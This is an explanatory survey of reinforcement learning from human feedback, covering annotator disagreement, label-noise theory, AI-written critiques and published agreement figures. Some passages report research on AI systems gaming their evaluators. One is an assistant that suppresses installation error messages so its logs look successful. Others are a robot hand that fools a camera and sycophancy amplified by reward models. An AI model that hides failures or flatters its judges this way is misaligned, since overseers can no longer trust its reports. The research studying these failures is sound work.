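# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the limits of human annotators: agreement, expertise and AI-written critiques

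## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It is best known for its use in chatbots. People compare several answers to the same request and record which they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) described RLHF as a key component in training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, the leading chat models of that year.

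Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and an engineer ordinarily writes the rule that sets the reward. This works for a game with a score, but it works badly for tasks such as explaining something clearly or scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and fitted the reward rule to their choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011 as "preference-based reinforcement learning"; the present name came later.

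In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training target can be no better than the human judgments behind it. Annotators, the people paid to judge model answers for training or testing, often disagree with one another, and they often miss errors in code and other hard material. Some researchers therefore propose giving annotators critiques written by an AI, or letting the AI do the judging. How much either proposal could achieve depends on how the training process uses each judgment.

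### One prompt, several answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. In one example, a user pastes in a short Python function and asks what the list C is for. The function computes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways of choosing r things out of n. The list holds one row of Pascal's triangle, cut off at position r, and each pass of the outer loop overwrites it with the next row.

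Plain GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options without selecting an answer. InstructGPT produced a fluent explanation that C stores the coefficient's values while the code "iterates through the values of n and r". Ouyang and colleagues note that this answer "isn't quite correct". Tracing the loops shows that n and r never change and that the function steps through two other variables.

Code was a tiny part of InstructGPT's training data, and the example served to show what the finished model could do. If a similar prompt came up for labeling, the developers would sample several answers from the language model under training, called the policy. An annotator would read the answers and mark the better one, creating a preference label. Choosing between InstructGPT's paragraph and GPT-3's four options would take seconds and require no knowledge of programming. If the same paragraph appeared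 beside a terse, correct sentence about Pascal's triangle, an annotator who does not program would have little to go on except tone and length. Both labels would contain a prompt, a winner and a loser, but no record of how sure the annotator was or whether anyone traced the loops.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for marks out of ten instead, but gave it up because two good annotators would use the scale differently and scores drifted during training as people got used to the model's output. Comparisons avoid these problems but don't record how much better the preferred answer was. In an example from Casper and colleagues, answers of type A are always worth 1 to the annotator. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the annotator notices their value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them 0. Type A then wins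 60% of the comparisons, although the annotator's ratings of type B average 4.

### From labels to scores

The reward model is a second model, trained on preference labels to give any answer a score. Usually it starts as a copy of the language model, with the last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula of 1952 for paired comparisons:

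P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. The annotator should pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 95% of the time when it leads by three. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points likewise gives a probability of winning. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

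Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to minimize, the loss, as

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the annotator preferred, y_l the one the annotator rejected, and E the average over all labels. If the reward model already puts the preferred answer one point ahead, that label adds 0.31 to the total. If it puts the preferred answer one point behind, the label adds 1.31, and it also pulls on the scores almost three times as hard. A surprising label therefore moves the reward model more than an expected one does. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a label that is surprising because the reward model was wrong from one that is surprising because the annotator was.

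The formula allows for some inconsistency, since it gives the worse answer a substantial chance of being chosen when two answers are similar in quality. That chance falls almost to zero when the gap is wide, but people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, whatever the clips show, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. This adjustment accounts for random lapses but not for a bias that all the annotators share.

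### From scores to behavior

In the last stage the annotator is gone. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two terms:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy is π, and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π gives to answers have moved from those π_ref gives, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty lowers that answer's score by 2.3β points.

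The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those that annotators compared. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages of fiction cheerfully, using an automatic sentiment score in place of people. Without the penalty, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which scored highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

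The objective has an exact solution, and it gives a sense of how much leverage the scores have:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(score/β); Z(x) makes the results add up to one. For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of one. At that setting, an undeserved advantage of a tenth of a point multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 2.7, and a full point multiplies them by about 22,000. Real training pushes the model in this direction but stops well short of the optimum, so the usual effect is smaller.

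The same equation lets direct preference optimization (DPO) skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for r and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels. They then fit the policy to the preference labels in one step. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says DPO makes training simpler and more stable. But DPO uses the same labels, so any problems with them affect it too.

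### Forty contractors

InstructGPT shows that a small group of people can supply the human feedback for a widely used model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. They wrote example answers for some of the roughly 13,000 prompts used to train the initial policy, and they ranked sampled answers to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons.

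To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had each annotator rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. But an annotator who ranks a plausible wrong answer first out of nine, when it belongs last, creates eight wrong labels. Nobody would have noticed such errors in most comparisons, because only one contractor looked at each, to save money.

Ouyang and colleagues say their model learned the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than human values. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The annotator was never the person who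 had asked the question, so had to guess what that person wanted.

There is some evidence that the learned preferences were not specific to the contractors who supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. All five groups came from one team working under one set of instructions, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models would predict other people's choices.

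Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. An AI rater is a model that labels or scores answers without a person judging each one; Rafailov and colleagues mention early versions in which people contributed only a written rubric. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running tests or comparing a result with a known answer. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preference rewards and verifier-based objectives side by side, which is evidence of what students now learn but not of how much any company uses each. In the binomial example, a machine can run the function with n = 5 and r = 2 and check that it returns 10, but no test run can settle whether a paragraph about list C would help the person who asked. Human labels are still useful in 2026 wherever no such check exists, and wherever developers want to know whether an AI rater's verdicts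 match those of people.

### Is judging easier than producing?

RLHF makes sense only if people can judge work that they could not, or would not, do themselves. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. For example, few people can design a robot's backflip joint by joint, but most can recognize one. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a system that imitates human demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, whereas a judge doesn't need to be good at the task.

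Leike and colleagues note that the assumption fails when the whole answer is "yes" or "no", because checking it is then as hard as working it out. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to write. The question about list C casts some doubt on this. The answer is an explanation, but checking it properly requires tracing the loops, which is most of the work of writing it. Even when checking an explanation is easier than writing one, it can still be too hard for the person doing it.

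To discuss how well annotators judge, one has to keep several measurements apart.

- The **agreement rate** is the share of items on which two judges give the same label. Two people who guess between two options will agree half the time, so researchers also report chance-corrected agreement, or kappa: the observed rate minus the chance rate, divided by one minus the chance rate. If the chance rate is 50%, agreement on 75% of items gives a kappa of 0.5. Cohen's kappa applies to two judges and Fleiss' kappa to more.
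- **Accuracy** is the share of labels that match a right answer established by other means. It exists only where there is such an answer.
- **Expertise** is knowledge of the subject that lets a judge check a claim instead of going by its manner. An annotator recruited with no subject screening is a crowdworker; one screened for the subject is an expert.

Annotators can agree with one another and all be wrong. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen, and annotators could not tell the difference. Because they all saw the same camera angle, adding more annotators would not have revealed the error.

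Annotators can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. One competent programmer may want a one-line answer about Pascal's triangle, while another may want a worked example for a beginner. A comparison is a contested item when competent annotators differ on it because of taste, values or an unclear request. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement was error and how much was taste.

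Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could solve, and fundamental ones, which could only be overcome with a method that is no longer RLHF. They consider mistakes from haste or boredom tractable, but they class people's inability to evaluate hard tasks as fundamental because it persists even when annotators have all the information and plenty of time. In an experiment they cite, evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries. They also consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled, because training on human approval then rewards misleading answers.

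Casper and colleagues slightly overstate their argument by calling some problems with RLHF "fundamental". They describe the boundary between these and other problems as soft, and they allow that better practice can ease many of the fundamental ones without removing them. Whether a problem is fundamental also depends on what counts as RLHF. Leike and colleagues had already proposed that AI systems trained earlier should help the user evaluate later ones. This is an example of what researchers now call scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people correctly judge work that they could not reliably judge unaided. A person who decides with an AI's help is still giving human feedback, so if such help works, the limit that Casper and colleagues describe applies only to unaided annotators.

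### The case for critiques

The case for AI help has five steps, and each can fail independently of the others.

1. Preference labels contain disagreement and error.
2. The error does not all average out.
3. Training turns what remains into behavior.
4. Critiques reduce it.
5. Better labels yield better models.

Averaging labels reduces random errors, which fall in either direction, but not systematic errors, which most annotators make in the same direction. If three annotators each err independently on one item in five, their majority vote is wrong on only about one in ten. A reward model trained on many similar comparisons gets some of the same benefit even when each comparison has a single label. When the errors are systematic, as with the robot hand, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

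Training can turn a shared habit of annotators into a model's behavior, as Ziegler and colleagues showed in 2019. They trained a policy on 60,000 labels to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. It learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came whole from the source. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles, and they also preferred a crude baseline that copies the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick way to make sure that a summary was accurate. Copied summaries were in fact more often accurate: 29 out of 30 for news, against 19 out of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples. Nobody had told the annotators to mark copying down, though Ziegler and colleagues had wanted a model that summarizes rather than copies.

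Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar effect in InstructGPT. The model replied that there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers had instructed annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and they thought the reward model had learned to favor hedged answers as a result. They did not test this guess.

A critique is a written list of claimed problems in an answer, usually attached to quoted passages, and a critic is a model prompted or trained to write critiques. For list C, a useful critique would quote the phrase about iterating through n and r and point out that neither changes. The annotator could then check that one claim instead of tracing the whole function. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in which human annotators describe what is wrong with a summary instead of ranking it. They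 reasoned that two people may disagree about the worst problem but still accept that the other has found a real one.

Experiments are needed to test whether critiques reduce labeling errors, and also whether better labels produce a better model, since the second does not follow from the first. If critiques mostly catch hasty slips, the labels would improve but the trained model might hardly change, because the reward model was already averaging those slips out. A larger batch of ordinary labels would have worked as well. Critiques are worth adding if they catch mistakes that annotators share, but they could also introduce new systematic errors if the critic makes the same false claim to every annotator.

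## What theory says about disagreement and error in the labels

Suppose that 74% of the labels on a pair of answers favor A over B. Annotators who read carefully might choose A nine times in ten, with haste reversing one label in five. Or B might have a hidden bug that 63% of annotators notice, while most of the others choose B for its polish. Or there may be no mistakes, and about three in four people like A's brevity while the rest want more detail. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the reward model gives A the same lead of about one point.

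More labels make up for reversed ones, and better checking exposes a missed bug, but neither settles a difference in taste. Most theoretical work on RLHF considers one cause of disagreement or error and proves what training would do if it were the only one.

### Labels that flip at random

Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers A, and let ε be the probability that the label flips. A label for A then comes either from a preference for A that survives or from a preference for B that flips:

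observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Suppose answer A is preferred with probability p = 0.9 and each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, so its lead over an even split falls from 40 percentage points to 24. In general, flipping multiplies the lead by 1 − 2ε. The better answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half and the same for every comparison.

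The model of carelessness in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leads to the same arithmetic. An annotator who pays attention to an item chooses like a random member of the population, and one who doesn't tosses a coin. Tossing a coin on 40% of items has the same effect as ε = 0.2. Doing so on every item gives only ε = 0.5, so carelessness alone can hide a preference but can't reverse it.

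Smaller leads take more labels to detect. For close comparisons, the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so it is 2.8 times as high at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as high at ε = 0.4. The multiple is higher for lopsided comparisons, almost six at p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, but they need few labels to begin with.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a matching result for direct preference optimization. With d adjustable parameters and n labels, the error of their trained policy is at most of order

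1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

so holding this bound steady takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The guarantee covers a corrected version of DPO. Ordinary DPO has a problem that more labels don't fix, because flips distort the gaps between scores as well as blurring them. At ε = 0.2, a true gap of 2.2 points shows up as 1.05 and a true gap of 5 points as 1.36. No gap can exceed 1.39, since no answer ever wins more than 80% of the labels. A model fitted to such labels barely separates a somewhat better answer from a far better one.

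Chowdhury and colleagues' correction subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · loss(label as recorded) − ε · loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε, that ε is the same for every comparison, that the policy has a simple log-linear form, and that the starting model's answers cover the relevant range. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by testing several values on held-out data.

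Correcting for flips on average doesn't reveal which labels flipped. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated how accurately someone who knew the true scores could identify flipped labels. If each comparison has one label, with a 50% prior chance of being flipped, the lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the gap between the two answers' true scores. When a careful annotator would pick the better answer 90% of the time (p = 0.9), that error rate is 10%, because the same annotator would pick the worse answer 10% of the time. Catching every flip among 100,000 comparisons would require gaps of more than 11 points, at which a careful annotator would pick the worse answer about once in 100,000 times.

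In a simplified linear model, Luo and colleagues prove that their method recovers the direction of people's preferences even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The result requires an initial fit that already points roughly the right way, and gaps between answers that are wide and grow with the dataset. Developers can therefore hope to learn people's preferences despite random errors, even though they can't expect to remove every error from the data.

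All of this depends on labels being right more often than wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption for individual annotators. Its method multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a trust value for each annotator, which is positive for a reliable annotator, near zero for one who guesses, and negative for one who is consistently backward. A backward annotator's labels become useful once reversed. However, reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which version is right. The method needs reliable annotators to outnumber backward ones. In synthetic tests that met this condition, it found the right version about 99% of the time. The policy experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models.

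### An error most annotators share

A team of good annotators can still be wrong more often than right on one kind of item. Imagine that answer A is correct and plain, while answer B is polished and has a hidden bug. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Annotators who see the bug choose A. Of those who don't, 30% choose A and the rest go for the polish. If a share q of annotators sees the bug, then

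A's win rate = q + 0.3(1 − q)

A's probability of winning a comparison passes one half at q ≈ 0.29. Below that detection rate, the reward model learns to score the buggy response higher. At q = 0.2, A wins only 44% of comparisons. With 100 labels, a majority would still favor A about one time in ten by chance, but with 1,000 labels that would happen less than one time in 10,000.

A dataset can contain pairs like this and still have a low average error rate. If they make up 5% of the dataset, and 10% of the other labels are wrong, the overall error rate is only about 12%. Applying Chowdhury and colleagues' correction at that rate would make the error on these pairs worse. The correction widens every lead to undo the shrinkage caused by flipped labels, so it would raise B's apparent win rate from 56% to 58%.

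*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general account of how a shared bias enters the reward model and then the policy. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's mistaken belief, but much of the algebra applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including a hidden bug. The key quantity is the average log-odds that annotators choose the answer with the trait, taken over all pairs in which only one answer has it. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices exactly, the reward model gives answers with the trait a higher average score precisely when this quantity is positive. If the fit is only approximate, the quantity has to exceed a margin that depends on the misfit.

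How far training then spreads the trait also depends on how common it was at the start. In the notation used for the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the change in the trait's share is

s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where s is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without it, and Z is the average over all answers. If the starting model never writes the bug, s is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

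To see what this means for a critic, suppose that in the hidden-bug example 20% of the starting model's answers are type B, the rest are type A, and β is 0.1. The last column below is for the exact optimum, so it overstates the effect of real training.

| | Annotators who see B's bug | A's win rate | A's lead in score | Buggy answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 74% |
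| Critic without false alarms | 50% | 65% | 0.62 | under 0.1% |
| Critic that also invents a bug in A 30% of the time | 50% | 53% | 0.12 | 7% |

The last row assumes that annotators believe the bug the critic invents in A. They choose B if they have missed B's real bug, and choose at random if both answers appear to have a bug. If the critic invented bugs in A more than 37.5% of the time, the reward model would again score B higher. Above 52.5%, annotators would do worse with the critic than without it.

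The 53% is also an average over pairs. If the critic writes one critique per pair and every annotator reads it, A wins 65% of the labels on most pairs but only 25% on those where the critic has invented a bug. If those pairs share a feature, such as an unusual but valid coding style, the reward model will learn to score responses with that feature lower.

Catching only the glaring bugs may not help much either. Suppose there are ten polished but buggy answers, and annotators choose each of the first nine 60% of the time but reject the tenth, whose bug is obvious, 99% of the time. The average log-odds of choosing a buggy answer are then slightly negative. Yet all but the gentlest training would make buggy answers more common, because the policy would drop the tenth answer and write more like the other nine. Shapira and colleagues warn that the average score determines the direction of change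 only under weak optimization, while strong optimization favors whatever scores highest.

They also tested whether existing reward models have such a bias. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored these answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Picking the top-scoring of several chatbot answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This supports the claim that reward scores affect how sycophantic a chatbot is, but it doesn't show that human labels caused the bias in those reward models. The theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimization.

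Shifts in the annotator's own state are another possible source of bias, besides sycophancy and missed bugs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats this bias as one that a reward model can learn and training can amplify.

### Annotators who see only part of the work

An AI system may do much of its work out of the annotator's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The annotator sees only a log of the session. The assistant can attempt the CUDA installation openly, skip it, or attempt it while suppressing error messages. If a suppressed attempt fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried. An annotator who rarely suspects suppression will prefer that log to one showing an error. Lang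 and colleagues calculated how suspicious the annotator must be for suppression to become a losing strategy, and their simulated assistant switched behavior at exactly that threshold.

Their general model has the annotator form a belief about what happened from the visible record, then choose according to the expected value under that belief. If the record depends only on what happened, with no randomness, RLHF with unlimited comparisons produces the policy whose work looks best to the annotator. Suppose this policy is not truly the best one, and the truly best one doesn't look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the learned policy must then show at least one of two faults:

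- **Deceptive inflation:** the annotator overestimates its work more than that of the best policy, and this makes it look better.
- **Overjustification:** it does worse work than the best policy, but the annotator underestimates it less.

Overjustification occurs in a second installation example, where the assistant fills the log with detail that the annotator doesn't want, because leaving it out would look like skipping a step. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The same result applies to DPO.

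Suspicion would also help with the hidden bug. If annotators who saw no bug chose the plain answer, A, half the time instead of 30%, A would get most of the labels at any detection rate above zero. But annotators who distrust polish will also mark down polished answers that are correct. As the logging example suggests, a model trained on their labels may then learn mainly to reassure them.

A developer might instead try to correct for what annotators can't see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes fails even if the developer knows the annotators' beliefs exactly. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the developer can't learn from comparisons of logs how much the annotator would object to suppression. In other cases, the annotators' choices contain enough information for the correction to work. In four small simulations,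 a version of RLHF that accounted for the annotator's view found the best policy in three, once by luck, while ordinary RLHF never found it.

Work from 2025 suggests more practical remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes a simple one, which is to show the reward model, during training, only what the annotator saw, so that it reads the same material the human judged. This is meant for cases where the model understands none of that material better than the annotator does. It therefore doesn't cover the hidden bug, which the annotator could see but not recognize, and which the model might recognize.

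*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after the evaluator has experienced the outcome, because judgments about the past are less uncertain and harder to influence than predictions. For code, this could mean running the program before asking the evaluator to judge it. The evaluator would still miss a bug that appears only on rare inputs.

Annotators can also misjudge what the model is able to do. In an example from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), an annotator compares partial routes and prefers the one that would be better if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. If the trained agent can't act perfectly, that preference leads to a worse policy. A study with human participants confirmed that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect which behavior they prefer.

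### When annotators want different things

Suppose the question about list C is a contested item, where half of all annotators always want a one-line answer and the other half always want a worked example. Each answer wins half the comparisons, so the reward model scores them equally, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent. If 70% want the one-line answer, the reward model scores it 0.85 points higher. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum then multiplies its odds against the worked example by almost 5,000, so worked examples almost disappear even though 30% of annotators wanted them.

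Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines such differences by a voting rule called the Borda count, so the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

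Unlike majority rule, the Borda count can give the top score to one answer even when most annotators prefer another. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B gets the top score. Without C in the pool, A would win. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer sampled. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Here, A's supporters could put A on top by claiming to prefer C to B.

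The Borda count also barely reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If, for example, 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, users gain 1.2 points on average, but they prefer the answer that mentions it in only 20% of comparisons.

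Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average benefit if the hidden variation is independent and follows the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. Without such a condition, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average, even from unlimited data. They regard this as only partly a defect, because the Borda count in effect replaces each person's strength of feeling with a percentile rank, which limits the influence of people with extreme preferences.

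The same theorem weakens the reassuring result about random flips, which assumed one flip rate for every comparison. If labels flip more often on hard material, random error can act like systematic error. For example, careful annotators might prefer a technical answer X to Y 90% of the time, X to Z 97% of the time, and Y to Z 80% of the time. If X is so hard to follow that 40% of labels involving it flip, X beats Y only 58% of the time and Z 59% of the time. Y still beats Z 80% of the time, so Y's average win rate is 61%, while X's is about 59%. The reward model therefore scores Y higher because it is easier to judge, even though a majority of labels still favor X over Y and no pair has a flip rate above one half.

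Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A divisive answer gets a wide curve because it sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats excellent ones.

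Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The researchers did not tell the reward model which criterion applied to which pair. On the separate halves, differences between answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, a sign of hidden context. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. The rate fell to 13% with a second version of the method that ranked each answer by the bottom of its predicted range of scores. This version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

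An answer can have a wide range of scores because only some annotators notice a bug in it, or because only some of them like it. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range would penalize both kinds, which is sensible for the answer with the bug but unfair to a good answer that suits a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with wide ranges, which is probably the only way to tell the two kinds apart.

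Forcing people to choose between answers may also exaggerate disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who saw them. In one of their examples, the date of independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They argue that any method that keeps only one winner discards other valid answers.

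That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. A reward model also scores every answer and doesn't have to discard any. Answers are lost later, if training pushes the policy hard toward the top score.

Contested items make it harder to check annotators' work. Liu and colleagues point out that a preference label usually has no true answer, because annotators may legitimately differ. A company that grades annotators against an expert's choices will therefore mark some down for their taste. Liu and colleagues propose testing whether annotators are consistent with themselves, and show that this can take fewer checks than comparison with an expert. The test can catch careless annotators without penalizing those with unusual taste, but it won't catch someone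 who misses the same bug twice.

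## How often annotators agree, and why they differ

Developers measure agreement by having more than one person label the same comparison. This uses labels that could have covered new material, so most projects check only a sample. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their comparisons to five annotators each. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool and usually collected one label for each remaining question.

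### The published figures

Other figures come from InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and two public datasets. For *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had about 70 crowdworkers judge a chatbot's answers to provocative questions. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models.

| Task | Who was compared | Options | Chance | Agreement | Kappa |
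|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful story continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two annotators | Best of 4 | 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Author and annotator | Best of 4 | 25% | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two authors | Best of 4 | 25% | 62% | 0.49 |
| Reddit summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two annotators | Best of 4 | 25% | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Author and annotator | Best of 4 | 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | Best of 4 | 25% | 61% | 0.48 |
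| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Two annotators | 2 | 50% | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Researcher and annotator | 2 | 50% | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Two researchers, hardest pairs | 2 | 50% | 65% | 0.30 |
| | Two researchers, easiest pairs | 2 | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| | Two researchers, after discussion | 2 | 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT, 2022) | Two annotators | 2 | 50% | 72.6% | 0.45 |
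| Helpfulness and harmlessness (Anthropic, 2022) | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | 50% | 63% | 0.26 |
| Safe or unsafe answer (Ji and colleagues) | Two crowdworkers | 2 | 51% | 82% | 0.63 |
| More helpful answer (Ji and colleagues) | Two crowdworkers | 2 | 50% | 62% | 0.25 |
| Less harmful answer (Ji and colleagues) | Two crowdworkers | 2 | 50% | 61% | 0.22 |
| Better chatbot answer, MultiPref (Jha) | Two experts | A, B or tie | 33% | 50% | 0.25 |

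Kappa is calculated from the two columns before it, assuming that people who guess choose every option equally often. For the safety labels, chance agreement is slightly above 50% because crowdworkers called 55% of the answers unsafe. The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper reports 38% and 46% agreement between authors and annotators, which conflicts with the fuller breakdown in its appendix. The rows above use the appendix figures.

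Raw agreement rates are a poor guide to who agreed most. Two authors picking the best of four summaries agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and an annotator choosing between two summaries agreed 73% of the time. After correction for chance, the two rates are almost equal.

Even with kappa, the rows aren't fully comparable, because the annotators judged different kinds of pairs and the studies handled ties differently. Stiennon and colleagues' hardest pairs were two summaries from the same model, sampled with a lot of randomness. Their easiest pairs set a summary from a weaker model against one written by a person. They also left out any comparison on which either judge was indifferent. MultiPref includes ties as an answer, so two people count as disagreeing if one sees no difference and the other sees a slight one.

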